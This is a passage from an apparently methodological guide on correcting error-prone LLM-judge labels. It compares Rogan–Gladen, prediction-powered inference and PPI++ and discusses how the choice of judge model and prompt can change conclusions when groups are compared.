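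For the example judge in the later meetings, ρ² is about 0.36, so in a very large corpus, 100 hand labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 156 hand labels alone. In a corpus of 300 turns, they would match only about 131, and it would be simpler to label the other 200 turns by hand as well. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, 100 hand labels in a very large corpus would match more than 500.

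The same work recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which for yes-or-no labels corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Below 0.2, it advises discarding the judge's labels and analysing only the human ones. It also sets a minimum of 15 hand labels and recommends at least 30 for each group in a comparison. These are rules of thumb from simulations, but they are a reasonable guide to whether a researcher should spend another day on the prompt or on labelling. A margin of 5 points in the later meetings would require about 380 hand-labelled turns without a judge, or about 245 using PPI++ with the existing judge. Labelling the extra 135 short turns may well take less time than building and checking a judge. The judge is still worth having if the researcher also wants to find and read the digressions.

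The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a better judge than PPI++ does. Lee and colleagues worked out when it gives a more precise rate than the same number of hand labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even at a true rate of 50%, the most favourable case. If both are 0.9, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. The example judge's specificity is too low for the correction to be more precise at any true rate. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbots' answers, and none was good enough. On an easier set of comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was.

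### When the labelled turns differ from the corpus

The case for Rogan–Gladen is stronger when the hand labels don't come from the corpus. The January labels, with 80 on-topic and 20 off-topic utterances, give four different answers for the later meetings:

| Method | Estimated on-topic rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 55% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 66% |
| PPI++ | 71% |
| January's human rate | 80% |

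Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both periods, but it allows the on-topic rate to change. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between people's labels and the judge's stays the same, but that difference depends on the on-topic rate. It is −4 points when 80% of turns are on-topic and about −15 points when 55% are. Lee and colleagues simulated test items with a true rate of 50% and labelled items with rates from 25% to 75%, and found that only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

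Its assumption can fail too. If January's digressions were about football and the later ones are about trains, a judge that mistakes talk about trains for talk about commuting by bicycle will have a lower specificity in the later meetings. Turns that a researcher has copied from unrelated conversations make the specificity look too high. The kinds of digression often change when the mix of topics changes, so labelling a fresh random sample is safer than relying on either assumption.

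The researcher can get a warning without labelling anything. The judge called 84% of the January sample on-topic but only 70% of the later turns. If the 100 utterances were a random sample of the later meetings, a gap that large would occur about once in a thousand samples.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by *s* + *t* − 1, which is called Youden's *J*. *J* is 0 for a judge that labels at random and for one that always answers "on-topic". In the second case, the formula divides zero by zero. When *J* is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the raw rate moves the corrected rate by 10 points.

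The formula can also give impossible answers. If the example judge called only 35% of a corpus on-topic, the corrected rate would be −9%, because a judge with a specificity of 0.60 should call at least 40% of any corpus on-topic. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0 and 1. A result well outside that range means that the estimated error rates don't fit the corpus, so the researcher should investigate before reporting 0%.

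If the judge matches every hand label, prediction-powered inference has no disagreements to correct for, so it treats the judge as perfect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests adding two invented items for each group, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them. This barely changes the estimate but widens the interval.

All these corrections also rely on the human label being correct. Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no single correct label. They propose giving the final result as a range instead, using disagreement among models to estimate how many texts are ambiguous. Correcting the judge's errors cannot narrow the range that contested utterances create, such as the 66% to 86% in the example with Ana, Ben and Carla.

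### Comparing groups

If a judge has the same error rates for two groups, the difference between the groups' raw on-topic rates is the true difference multiplied by *J*. With the example judge, whose *J* is 0.55, a true gap of 20 points between two teams appears as 11 points. The raw gap is in the right direction, and dividing it by 0.55 gives the true gap.

If the judge's error rates differ between two teams, their raw on-topic rates can differ even when their true rates are the same. Suppose both teams are on-topic 80% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.60 for the first team and 0.80 for the second, whose digressions are more obvious. The raw rates are 84% and 80%, a statistically significant difference with 1,000 turns from each team. Correcting both rates with the first team's error rates gives 80% and 73%, which widens the gap from 4 points to 7.

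*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case in real data. Judge models marked two other models' answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large, one of the judges, had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Points | 95% interval |
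|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but put the lead at three times its true size.

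Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each group, with an interval for the difference. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but failing to find a clear difference isn't enough to justify one. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead with each judge.

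A judge can have this problem even when its agreement score is high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* shows this with artificial data in which the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. A new prompt makes a chatbot's feedback shorter and improves it by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge's scores show no improvement (−0.08 points), although its agreement with people is 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 15 human-scored items for each version, the corrected estimate is an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. In simulations with yes-or-no labels and a strongly biased judge, about 37% of tests found a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%, even with a kappa of 0.81.

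But correction can also make a good comparison worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers. GPT-4.1's raw labels gave the correct order in 86% of trials, but the corrected rates did so in only 46%. Each chatbot's error rates were estimated from a small labelled set, and the noise in those estimates added more error than the correction removed by reducing bias. When they hand-labelled 40% of the data instead of 10%, correction raised the figure from 61% to 75%. With a small hand-labelled set, a researcher comparing groups should report both the raw and the corrected difference, and treat the direction as uncertain if the two have opposite signs.

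### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

A researcher comparing groups can usually choose from several reasonable judges, and each one's errors may favour a different group. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this choice changes a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than in the other", once with the human labels and once with each model's.

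Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the model or prompt, whether or not anyone intended it. With GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaging the two kinds of case gives an overall risk of 31% for GPT-4o, compared with about 50% for the smallest models.

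Accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. In one relevance task from Gilardi and colleagues' tweet dataset, a combination of model and prompt with an F1 of 0.96 still led to the wrong conclusion for 16% of hypotheses. High agreement between the human labellers didn't predict a lower risk.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above counts as a wrong conclusion, and error rates came close to 70% near the threshold. Human labels can also miss a real difference, and a model that finds it is then marked wrong. However, the overall risk changed little when Baumann and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the human results. About half the hypotheses compared texts that contained a certain keyword with texts that didn't. A judge that responds to words instead of meaning will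 have different error rates in two such groups, so this design may lead to more wrong conclusions than a comparison between teams or months. The models are also old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors.

The results on deliberate manipulation don't depend on whether the human labels are right. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. A high figure is unsurprising with around 100 combinations to search, but it was still 70% with only the seven best models. In 68% of the cases with a real difference, some combination reversed it. A reader who sees only the chosen judge can't tell whether the researcher searched for one that gave the desired result.

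The choice of judge model can change the estimated size of an effect even when it doesn't change the direction. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an experiment on students' science writing, with eight models scoring the essays. The estimated effect of the teaching method ranged from 0.11 with one model to 0.22 with another.

Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. Using only 100 human labels kept false differences to around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% with uncorrected model labels. Two statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference also reduced false differences, one of them to the intended 5%, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real ones. An analysis that reports differences too readily will also miss fewer real ones, so this isn't a flaw in the corrections. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average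 than for any method that used a model. In theory, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as the human labels alone, but this is guaranteed only for large samples.

A researcher comparing on-topic rates should choose the judge model and prompt before looking at either group's rate, and report every combination they tried. Running two or three other reasonable judges on the same turns takes little extra work. If Mara's team has a higher on-topic rate than Jonas's with one judge and a lower rate with another, the researcher needs more hand labels from both teams before claiming a difference.
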